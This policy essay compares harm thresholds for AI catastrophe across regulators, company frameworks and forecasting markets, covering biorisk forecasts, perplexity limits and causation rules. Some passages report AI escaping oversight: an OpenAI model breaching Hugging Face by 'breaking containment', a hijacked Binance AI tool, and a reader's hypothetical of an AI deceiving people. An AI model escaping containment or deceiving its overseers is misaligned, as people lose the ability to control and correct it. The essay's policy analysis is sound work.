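Safety regulators disagree about how much extra weight a large accident deserves. The line that British inspectors used for chemical sites allows a tenth of the frequency for ten times the deaths, so it gives large accidents no extra weight. Models A and B would both exceed it by a factor of 12,000. The Dutch nuclear industry's rule, which Koessler and colleagues cite, is much stricter about large accidents. It allows an accident that kills 10 × N people a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N²:

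| Deaths | Dutch limit per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The rule divides the allowed probability by 100 each time the number of deaths grows tenfold. By this rule, Model B is 50,000 times further over the limit than Model A. But for an accident that killed 3 million people, the rule would allow a chance of only about 1 in 9 quadrillion a year. No company could show that its model met such a limit, so applying the rule to AI might amount to a ban.

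Other industries don't provide a single limit to copy either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits regulators accept range from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. Regulators agree more closely about the risk to any one person, and many use a limit of 1 in a million a year. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death from each plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When the risk falls between the two limits, this kind of system generally requires operators to keep reducing it until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

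A limit also needs a unit, and AI has no obvious one. Aviation's limit of one in a billion applies to each flight-hour, so an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year could have a yearly risk of about 3 in a million. An AI limit could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten companies each had a yearly limit of 1 in 1,000, the total risk could reach about 1% a year.

A limit that covers fewer dangers should be stricter. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90.

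For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on the increase in risk that AI causes. They would state it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline is contentious because, if a company may assume that its competitors will soon release equally dangerous models, its own model adds almost nothing, and every company can make the same argument.

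### Biological weapons, where forecasts stand in for a test

Anterola and colleagues could not find a test for biological weapons comparable to the simulated network. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, getting materials, enhancing the pathogen, preparing it for use, releasing it and evading detection. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at the six stages.

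Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has an 80% chance of completing each of four stages and a 5% chance of completing each of the other two. The overall chance of success is 0.8⁴ × 0.05², or about 0.1%. A model that guaranteed success at the four easier stages would raise it to 0.25%, while one that only doubled the chance at each of the two hard stages would raise it to 0.41%. A test score therefore means little unless the test covers the hard stages, and most existing tests cover planning and laboratory troubleshooting. The best models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about problems with virus experiments, while human experts score about 22%. But the VCT doesn't measure whether someone could prepare or release a virus.

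Anthropic's trials, in which people plan an attack with or without a model's help, come closer. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the doubling that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so these differences may be noise, and outsiders can't repeat the trials. Any estimate is also hard to check, because there is almost no record of sophisticated biological attacks.

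The alternative is to ask experts what a given test result would imply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They first gave an estimate without conditions, then gave estimates under various assumptions about AI.

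| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five expert teams on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals), and governments would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

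These forecasts provide the necessary link between a harm threshold and a capability. If a regulator accepted at most a 0.5% yearly chance of such an epidemic, either AI ability in the table would require safeguards, and the package of safeguards that experts considered would bring the risk from influenza synthesis back within the limit. With a limit of 2%, neither ability would require safeguards. With a limit of 0.1%, the risk would be too high even without assuming a more capable AI.

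Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team on the VCT until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A safeguard tied to the test would have started by then, five years before one scheduled for 2030.

The early result also makes the 1.5% harder to interpret. Experts who thought the test was very hard may have pictured a much more powerful AI passing it, one that could also help with the rest of an attack. They might lower their estimate after seeing what o3 could and couldn't do. The fivefold rise also compares two possible worlds that would probably differ in more than whether AI passes the test, so it doesn't measure the harm caused by this one ability. Anterola and colleagues treat expert-level performance on the VCT as necessary but not sufficient to trigger a future biological threshold.

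Their future threshold would also be higher than the legal one. They aim it at mass-casualty attacks because the companies' own thresholds do, and they admit that it would trigger too late for attacks that kill just over 50 people.

### Measuring the speed of progress instead

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on a sudden increase in the speed of progress. A model crosses it if its developer's scores have risen at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They don't estimate expected harm because, although an AI that speeds up research could make every other danger worse, there is no list of attacks to count or history to draw on.

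This rule is derived from the companies' policies. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speedup for "several months", while Anthropic used a twofold speedup for a year. If "several" means three, the two are equivalent, because each produces 12 extra months of progress ((5 − 1) × 3 = 12 and (2 − 1) × 12 = 12).

For Mythos Preview, they used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before the model's announcement, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, from March 2024 to February 2025, was 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos Preview was well below the threshold. It had gained about seven of the twelve extra months of progress that either company's rule would require.

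This rule is easy to apply, but it triggers late. A model's score reflects research done before the model existed, so by the time the threshold is crossed, the new model may already be speeding up work on the next one. A company could also lower its apparent speed by delaying a release. And the index doesn't show whether progress sped up because of AI or because the company bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may deserve extra safeguards whatever its cause, since society would have less time to prepare for every danger.

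The speed is becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They work at METR, which evaluates AI models. In a separate study of Anthropic, most of the METR staff involved estimated that the speedup on well-specified tasks was about twofold, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. That is close to Anthropic's doubling but far from a factor of five. METR warns in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

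### Triggers that leave harm out

Some triggers don't require anyone to estimate harm. The simplest is a limit on training computation, such as California's, but it covers less as training becomes more efficient.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure that takes efficiency into account. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next token in a text. For each token in the text, testers take the probability p that the model gave it before seeing it. The average of −ln p is the log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower number means better predictions.

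overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the company's figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

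(The last column is a conversion that assumes natural logarithms. The "typical" probability is a geometric mean.)

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. He thinks AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026), and that progress might then outrun safety work. He didn't say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

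Perplexity has an advantage over computation. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, the model may fall below a limit on computation, but its perplexity will be about the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity for this reason but wasn't sure it was the right measure for slowing development.

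Anthropic's reply came on December 4. In it, Kaplan welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but objects that loss doesn't reflect the abilities that models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives figures from the reply:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
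| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was 12 points more capable. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher, which is nearly a year's progress at the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year.

Anthropic also objects that developers can change the number by adjusting how they train a model or format the evaluation, and that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The second objection seems more serious, because a common test could standardize the formatting but wouldn't remove the incentive to use more reinforcement learning. Anthropic would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

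Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much a limit on how low perplexity can go could slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the overall trend for the best models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, and companies that could no longer lower perplexity would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

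Even halving the speed might be very valuable. A threshold based on perplexity can cover dangers that nobody has thought of, while one based on expected harm covers only the scenarios that someone has written down. Developers can also measure perplexity directly, which avoids arguments about how many phishing attempts a model would add.

But perplexity can't show whether a model is safe to release. A model has the same perplexity whether anyone can download it or only its developer's staff can use it, yet Anterola and colleagues estimate the added harm at $135.8 billion a year in the first case and less than $10 million in the second. Perplexity also doesn't change when a company adds a filter that blocks questions about viruses.

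Someone still has to choose the number at which development stops. A person who wants to prevent any attack that kills 50 people would probably choose a limit that today's models have already passed, while someone who worries only about extinction might allow a few more steps. Pachocki's proposal ties each limit to progress in monitoring instead of to a death toll. This can postpone the disagreement, but developers would still face it when choosing the first limit.

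## How would anyone establish that a threshold had been crossed?

Developers run capability tests before any harm happens, but someone has to decide after a disaster whether it crossed the harm threshold. The death toll may be the easiest part to settle. Everyone might agree that 120 patients died but disagree about whether AI caused the deaths and whether they count as one incident or 120 separate ones.

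The wording of a threshold can decide whether it has been crossed, even when nobody disputes the facts. In its May and June 2026 survey, LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

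### Did AI cause it?

Metaculus' question about an "AI malfunction" that kills 100 people or does $1 billion in damage seems to have started as a draft about any event "precipitated by AI". When the drafter asked for comments in *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, a reader brought up MCAS, the Boeing flight-control software that investigators linked to two crashes that killed 346 people. MCAS wasn't AI, but a similar future system might be partly AI. The reader wanted to separate disasters in which an AI unexpectedly fails from those in which it works reasonably well but people use it badly, and the malfunction requirement excludes the second kind.

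Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a prediction market question written by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, uses a different test. AI must be the "primary cause" of the harm, meaning roughly that it is legally or morally at fault. A bridge collapse would count if an AI designed the bridge and nobody reviewed the design, but not if an engineer who knew that the AI makes mistakes approved it, because the engineer would then be at fault. A company could therefore prevent harm caused by its AI from counting by having an employee approve all of the AI's work without checking it carefully.

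Under a "but for" test, a disaster counts as caused by AI only if it would not have happened without AI. Metaculus uses one in its question about AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, which requires that the event would have been impossible or extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the year before it. The one-year limit excludes remote causes, but it could also exclude a disaster caused by a virus that an AI designed in 2040 and a cult released in 2043.

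California's phrase "materially contribute" can cover cases that fail a "but for" test. Suppose two chatbots each give a terrorist complete instructions for a nerve agent. He would have succeeded with only one of them, so neither was necessary, but both arguably contributed.

The table applies these clauses to three hypothetical disasters, all large enough to meet the harm thresholds. The last row covers only causation, but California also requires a listed kind of conduct, which would probably exclude the bridge and the system that fails.

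| Causation clause | An engineer approves an AI's bridge design and the bridge collapses | A terrorist uses an AI's design for a new, far more powerful bomb | Staff skip required checks on an AI system, which then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI malfunction (Metaculus) | Only if the engineer wasn't negligent | No | No |
| AI as primary cause (Carlini) | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Direct result of the AI's decisions or output (Manifold) | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
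| "But for" AI | Yes, unless the engineer would have made the same mistake alone | Yes | Yes |
| Material contribution (California) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Manifold row comes from *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*. Its creator lists the collapse of an AI-designed building as an example that would count. But when a trader asked whether the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers in 2024 would count if a chatbot had written the bug, the creator was reluctant to blame AI for code that a person had reviewed and submitted. The creator also said that a terrorist attack would count if ChatGPT invented a new type of bomb, but said elsewhere that an AI used only as a research assistant would not.

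The clearest conflict is in the last column. A trader described a case in which people fail to check on an AI although their contract requires it, and Manifold's creator called it a clear yes. But Metaculus excludes harm from a failure to monitor the system, so the same deaths could settle one question as yes and the other as no.

Stricter wording doesn't solve the problem. Manifold's market *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* required AI to cause the harm "directly and unambiguously", and a trader objected that nothing would ever qualify. The creator replied that the phrase was meant to exclude rumor and speculation.

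Sometimes the facts needed to establish that a threshold was crossed are missing. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tries them on ten cases. The criteria excluded one case, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that the accused used AI. The paper points out that an AI developer can often see a dangerous conversation but not what the user does next, while the people who see the harm can't see the conversation.

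### One disaster or a thousand accidents?

Manifold's $1 billion question covers a single event and excludes cumulative damage from several incidents. One of its examples is a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves. At the question's rate of $10 million per death, those deaths come to exactly $1 billion, but they could easily be separate incidents spread over several years.

Other questions add up harm over a period. Carlini's allows three days. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* combines deaths from different AI systems if they occur within 365 days. Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* requires "one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents", but when a trader asked about self-driving cars, the creator said that deaths caused by a fleet would count as they accumulated, even if the cars were safer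 than human drivers.

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars took over a quarter of the driving and were ten times as safe as human drivers, their crashes would kill 1,000 people a year instead of 10,000.

| Counting rule | Deaths that count together |
|---|---|
| One event | The few in each crash |
| Three days | About 8 |
| 365 days | 1,000 |
| Running total over ten years | 10,000 |

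Under the last two rules, a technology that saves 9,000 lives a year reaches a threshold of 1,000 deaths. A large enough fleet would reach it even if only deaths within a three-day window counted. If cars this safe did all the world's driving, crashes would kill about 1,000 people every three days, though the cars wouldn't cause all of those crashes.

Subtracting the lives saved would fix this, but then a software update that killed 1,000 people in one afternoon would not cross the threshold if the cars had saved more than that over the year. Most people would want to use gross deaths for sudden failures and net deaths for routine risk.

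The opposite mistake is to judge each harm separately and never add them up. Gomez and colleagues describe how users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualized images of people without their consent at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Any one image might rate as a minor or substantial harm, but millions together might be severe. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A "but for" test is nearly useless here, because nobody can tell whether a particular person would have come to harm without a particular conversation. California's single-incident wording does not provide for adding such cases together.

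European financial firms already have to combine computer failures that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues apply the same rule to AI. Combining incidents helped, but the images and the psychological harm still didn't reach "severe" in any one category of their scale, which had no good measure of distress or lost dignity.

For harm that never stops, one proposal is to monitor the rate, as banks do with fraud, and report an abnormal rise. This would avoid a permanent alarm. But someone has to decide what rate is normal, and at present that would be the developers. If a harm was already high when measurement began, it might never trigger a report.

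### What counts as a billion dollars?

In January 2025, investors sold technology shares in response to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the shares lost about $1 trillion in value. The loss was a thousand times California's dollar threshold, but almost nobody would call it a catastrophe. No AI system had done anything wrong, and the shares fell largely because investors thought AI might require less spending on hardware than they had expected, which was good news for anyone buying AI services.

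California's exemption for falls in share prices excludes the DeepSeek sell-off, and so do the rules of Manifold's $1 billion question. Those rules don't count a fall in a company's shares after its AI says something embarrassing, or a brief crash like the one in May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour. But another Manifold question, about an AI disaster that does $1 trillion in damage before 2070, has no explicit exclusion for falls in share prices, so a trader could argue that the DeepSeek sell-off was large enough to count.

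Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, by contrast, counts "economic harm from market disruptions" towards a threshold of $100 million. Other definitions of damage exclude the market disruption from DeepSeek, but this question excludes it because the damage has to come from an AI that behaves in unintended ways or evades oversight.

Excluding every market loss would go too far. If a faulty trading system caused a crash and a pension fund had to sell at the bottom, its members would be poorer for life even if prices recovered the next day. Whoever bought the shares would gain, so society would lose less than the fund did. A definition could count only losses that last and that nobody else gains from, but economists might need years to calculate them.

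### Two events from 2026

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking was the only new step and that the others needed no AI.

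In the other event, an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, which Axios described as "breaking containment". The breach was a serious failure of control, but the harm was far below any of the numerical thresholds.

The table compares both events with the main definitions. The comparisons are interpretations of the definitions' wording, not findings by a court, a regulator or a platform.

| Definition | Binance theft | Hugging Face breach |
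|---|---|---|
| California's catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion) | Large enough, but probably the wrong kind of conduct | The right kind of conduct, but too little harm |
| Metaculus (100 deaths or $1 billion) | Large enough, but people directed the attack | Probably a malfunction, but too little harm |
| Manifold (100 deaths or $1 billion) | Large enough, but AI may not have led the attack | Apparently led by AI, but too little harm |
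| LEAP's lower threshold (50 deaths or $100 billion) | Too small | Too small |
| MIT study (1 million deaths or $100 billion) | Severe, not catastrophic | Too small |
| OpenAI's severe harm (thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions) | Too small | Too small |
| EU serious incident | Possibly | Possibly |
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Probably needs an international response | Needs an international response |

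The theft was more than six times California's dollar threshold. But the law counts a theft or cyberattack only if the model commits it without meaningful human oversight, and people planned this one for months. Because Binance had lost control of its own tool, a lawyer could argue instead that the model evaded the control of its developer or user, which is also on the law's list. But "evading" control more naturally describes something the model does than something that hackers do to it. It would also matter whether the tool ran on a frontier model.

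Segal's point doesn't settle whether the theft meets a "but for" test. However ordinary the other steps were, the theft depended on AI if hijacking the tool was the only way to reach the money, but not if a stolen password would have worked as well. Only Binance's investigators and the hackers are likely to know whether there was another way.

In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, an AI was clearly responsible but did too little damage to cross a harm threshold. Under California's law, OpenAI would have to report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. Gomez and colleagues would escalate any loss of developer control at once, whatever the harm, just as countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox.

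Two people can read the same incident reports and rate the harm differently. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on ten incidents and rated each incident for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more, at 0.56, on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Ten incidents is a small sample, but the reviewers had the same instructions and couldn't use outside information, so differences in the facts they had can't explain their disagreement.

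Several AI models matched the reviewers' agreed ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. The most consistent, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same answer 94% of the time when asked again. An AI judge could make resolution more predictable, but it might repeat the same mistake every time. Some people would also object to an AI deciding whether AI was to blame.

### Questions that nobody can score

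Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity before 2030, and it trades at 5 cents. A trader who thinks the true chance is 20% would normally buy it. But she would be dead if it paid out, so she could never spend the dollar, and if she survives, she loses her 5 cents. Betting against extinction costs 95 cents and pays $1 if she survives. Traders who care only about winnings would therefore push the price towards zero, even if they were terrified of extinction.

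Prices for distant dates can stay higher because betting against extinction ties up money for so long. Someone who pays 88 cents in 2025 to collect $1 in 2060 earns about 0.4% a year. A price of 12% may therefore reflect little more than traders' reluctance to wait that long for their money.

Forecasters who don't bet face the same difficulty. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For a forecast of human extinction, the score can be calculated only if humanity survives. A forecast of 20% then scores 0.04, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect 0.

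Even a disaster that leaves survivors can make it hard to establish that a threshold was crossed. Commenting on a Manifold question about AI killing at least a billion people, one trader doubted many people expected the site to still exist if that happened, and suggested asking instead about a sudden disaster with more than 100 deaths.

One workaround is to cancel the market early, as with Eliezer Yudkowsky's question about extinction before 2030. Traders are betting on how opinion will change before the market closes in 2027. If everyone expected opinion to stay the same, traders would have no way to profit, even if the danger were great.

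Another method is a resolution council, a panel whose verdict forecasters agree in advance to accept. It can handle disputes about causation as long as its members survive the catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of skeptics and concerned forecasters, 80% of the panel would have to blame AI for a catastrophe to count, so 75% wouldn't be enough. Forecasters therefore have to predict the panel's opinions as well as the event.

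The institute's 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, a method Karger and colleagues had proposed. Forecasters earn points for predicting other forecasters' answers, so the method doesn't require a known outcome. The hope is that people who are good at this are also good at predicting events. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, says that there is some evidence of this for short-range questions but that nobody knows whether it holds over decades.

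People who scored well also tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for the whole group. The lower figure might deserve more trust, but it comes from only five people. Superforecasters, who were generally less worried, got better scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The method also gives forecasters a reason to ignore alarming information that others have missed.

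### Predicting what a panel will say

LEAP used a related method in its question about the pace of AI progress. People may well disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid, so LEAP asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a probability.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how far a vote share can differ from a probability. In a simplified version of its example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average vote share she expects is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%. LEAP scored answers by squared error, so that average was her best answer. If LEAP had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the share she expects in the more likely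 case, even though her beliefs were the same.

Few respondents are likely to have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and most of that described the scenarios. At least one superforecaster later admitted to answering as if it had asked for a probability. The answers are therefore probably a mix of vote shares and probabilities, and nobody can separate them now.

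Ezra Karger defended the method with the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will say that progress is rapid whatever happens. Bob's prediction of what his colleagues will say is still useful, and researchers can reward him for accuracy. The critic accepted that scorable questions have value but replied that one question can't separate Bob's view of the world from his view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% might think two clear outcomes are equally likely, or might think the panelists answer at random.

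The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings didn't depend on this question, and the critic largely agreed. The critic proposed asking directly for the probability and adding separate questions about the panel, which researchers could score.

The same confusion could affect a harm threshold. If forecasters predict that 30% of a future panel will blame AI for a pandemic, they might think a pandemic is likely but expect the panel to be divided over AI's role, or think one is unlikely but expect the panel to blame AI almost unanimously. A policymaker would need to know which of these the forecasters meant.

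### Early answers or clear ones

Forecasts that use a low harm threshold can be checked sooner. By 2025, only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and none of those 38 was about a catastrophe.

When the threshold is high, the absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence about whose forecast was better. In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and AI experts put it at 12%. If someone trusts the two groups equally today and no catastrophe occurs by 2100, they should end up only about 53% confident that the superforecasters had the better estimate, because the superforecasters had given that outcome a 97.9% chance and the experts had given it 88%.

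LEAP's lower threshold would be more informative about which group forecasts better. Experts gave a 62% chance that it would be crossed by 2050, and the public gave 35%. Someone who trusted both groups equally beforehand would be about 64% confident in the experts' estimate if it was crossed by then, and about 63% confident in the public's if it wasn't. One result can't settle which group is better, but several at this level would start to.

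However, these gains depend on agreement about whether the event happened, and agreement is hardest to reach for small disasters. Ordinary accidents, crimes and human mistakes regularly kill 50 people or cost $1 billion, so AI will often be one cause among several. Metaculus asked whether a major cyberattack would use language models "in some important way" before 2025. Forecasters gave this almost no chance, and the question resolved as no. State-backed hackers later used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up an espionage campaign against critical infrastructure in several countries. That case would have been harder to resolve, because people could argue about whether the attack was "major" and whether the model's role was "important".

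If a tenth of humanity died, the scale of the loss would be unmistakable, but the cause might be unclear. If generals on both sides of a nuclear war had relied on AI advice, for example, survivors could argue for years about whether as many people would have died without it.

A clear answer may also come too late to be useful. In the discussion of the draft Metaculus question, one reader thought that if an AI deceived people in pursuit of its own goals and did $1 billion in damage, it would be "rather too late to learn our lesson". Another expected every earlier warning to be open to dispute, like smoke under a door that might or might not mean a fire. If both are right, even a $1 billion threshold is too high to give timely warning of deceptive AI, and people will have to act on evidence they still disagree about.

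Incidents like the Hugging Face breach can provide evidence before anyone dies. Investigators can often establish from computer logs that a model left its test environment, which is easier than deciding what caused 50 deaths. But forecasters would still have to estimate how many such escapes could have ended in a disaster.

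## Does the choice of threshold change which protections come first?

In theory, governments should prioritize different protections under a low harm threshold than under a high one. LEAP's forecasters most often expected a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from a cyberattack. A government trying to prevent such a disaster would probably pay for backup systems in hospitals, faster software repairs and better fraud detection. If it wanted only to prevent the death of a tenth of humanity, it would probably concentrate on engineered pandemics and on AI systems that escape human control, since few other AI dangers could kill so many people.

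Something like this happens with nuclear weapons. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about them at three thresholds.

| By 2030 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people in a single event | 4% | 4.5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | 0.5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.001% | 0.02% |

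(Only four nuclear experts answered the question about 1,000 deaths, and 13 answered the others.)

Keeping a single warhead away from terrorists could prevent an event at the lowest threshold. At the threshold of 10% of humanity, some forecasters ruled out terrorists because such groups couldn't plausibly acquire hundreds of weapons. Forecasts of extinction depended heavily on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Someone worried only about extinction might therefore put emergency food supplies ahead of guarding individual warheads. Preventing false alarms would help at all three thresholds.

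For AI, some of the best evidence is which dangers companies track, and it fits the theory less well.

### Dangers that companies stopped tracking

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, for example to swing an election. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), OpenAI would stop testing models for this risk before release and would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring after release.

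OpenAI explained that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for tracked dangers, which include its definition of severe harm. So the harm threshold probably played a part. But a lower threshold in the same units might not have kept persuasion on the list. A propaganda campaign that swings an election may kill nobody and cause no damage measurable in dollars, so it could fall below a threshold of 50 deaths as well as one of thousands. The choice to count only deaths, grave injuries and dollars probably mattered more than how high the threshold was set.

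Persuasion may also have failed a different criterion, since OpenAI didn't say which ones it failed. A safety researcher outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that manipulation is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

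*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the new version, accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem of AI persuasion but objects that OpenAI didn't even keep persuasion as a research category. The objection is good because OpenAI created research categories for abilities that don't meet its criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and a model that could talk officials into a war would seem to qualify. Another research category, long-range autonomy, does cover part of the danger, because it includes a model's ability to trick people during a cyberattack.

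Anthropic made larger cuts in February 2026, when it dropped nuclear and radiological dangers in version 3.0 of its policy. It also removed references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but never a formal category. Anthropic gave no reason. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund speculate that Anthropic may have come to think these dangers unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

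| Change | Reason given | Does a high harm threshold explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion | Needs society-wide solutions and doesn't fit the criteria | Partly |
| OpenAI moves nuclear and radiological dangers to research categories | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting | No |
| OpenAI puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones | Biological attacks could do more harm | Severity explains it, but not any particular threshold |
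| Anthropic drops nuclear and radiological dangers | None | Probably not for nuclear |
| Anthropic drops references to cyber operations | None | Possibly |

The cyber change fits the theory best. Anthropic had by then replaced its numerical definition of catastrophe with one based on existential threats and global destabilization, and most cyberattacks would fall far short of that. But a nuclear war could easily destabilize global systems, so a higher threshold doesn't explain well why Anthropic dropped nuclear risks. Anthropic may have thought, as OpenAI did, that classified knowledge and the difficulty of getting fissile material limit how much a chatbot can help. OpenAI also kept cybersecurity among its three tracked areas despite its high threshold, perhaps because an attack can cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without killing anyone.

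Some of the missing dangers reappear in the documents that companies write to comply with the law. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework covers harmful manipulation as well as nuclear and radiological weapons, and Anthropic's separate compliance framework must cover the weapons and cyberattacks listed in California's law. Anthropic says it wants to keep its own policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. These dangers were added back mainly because the rules list them by name. Lowering the threshold's death count without listing specific dangers might have brought back fewer of them.

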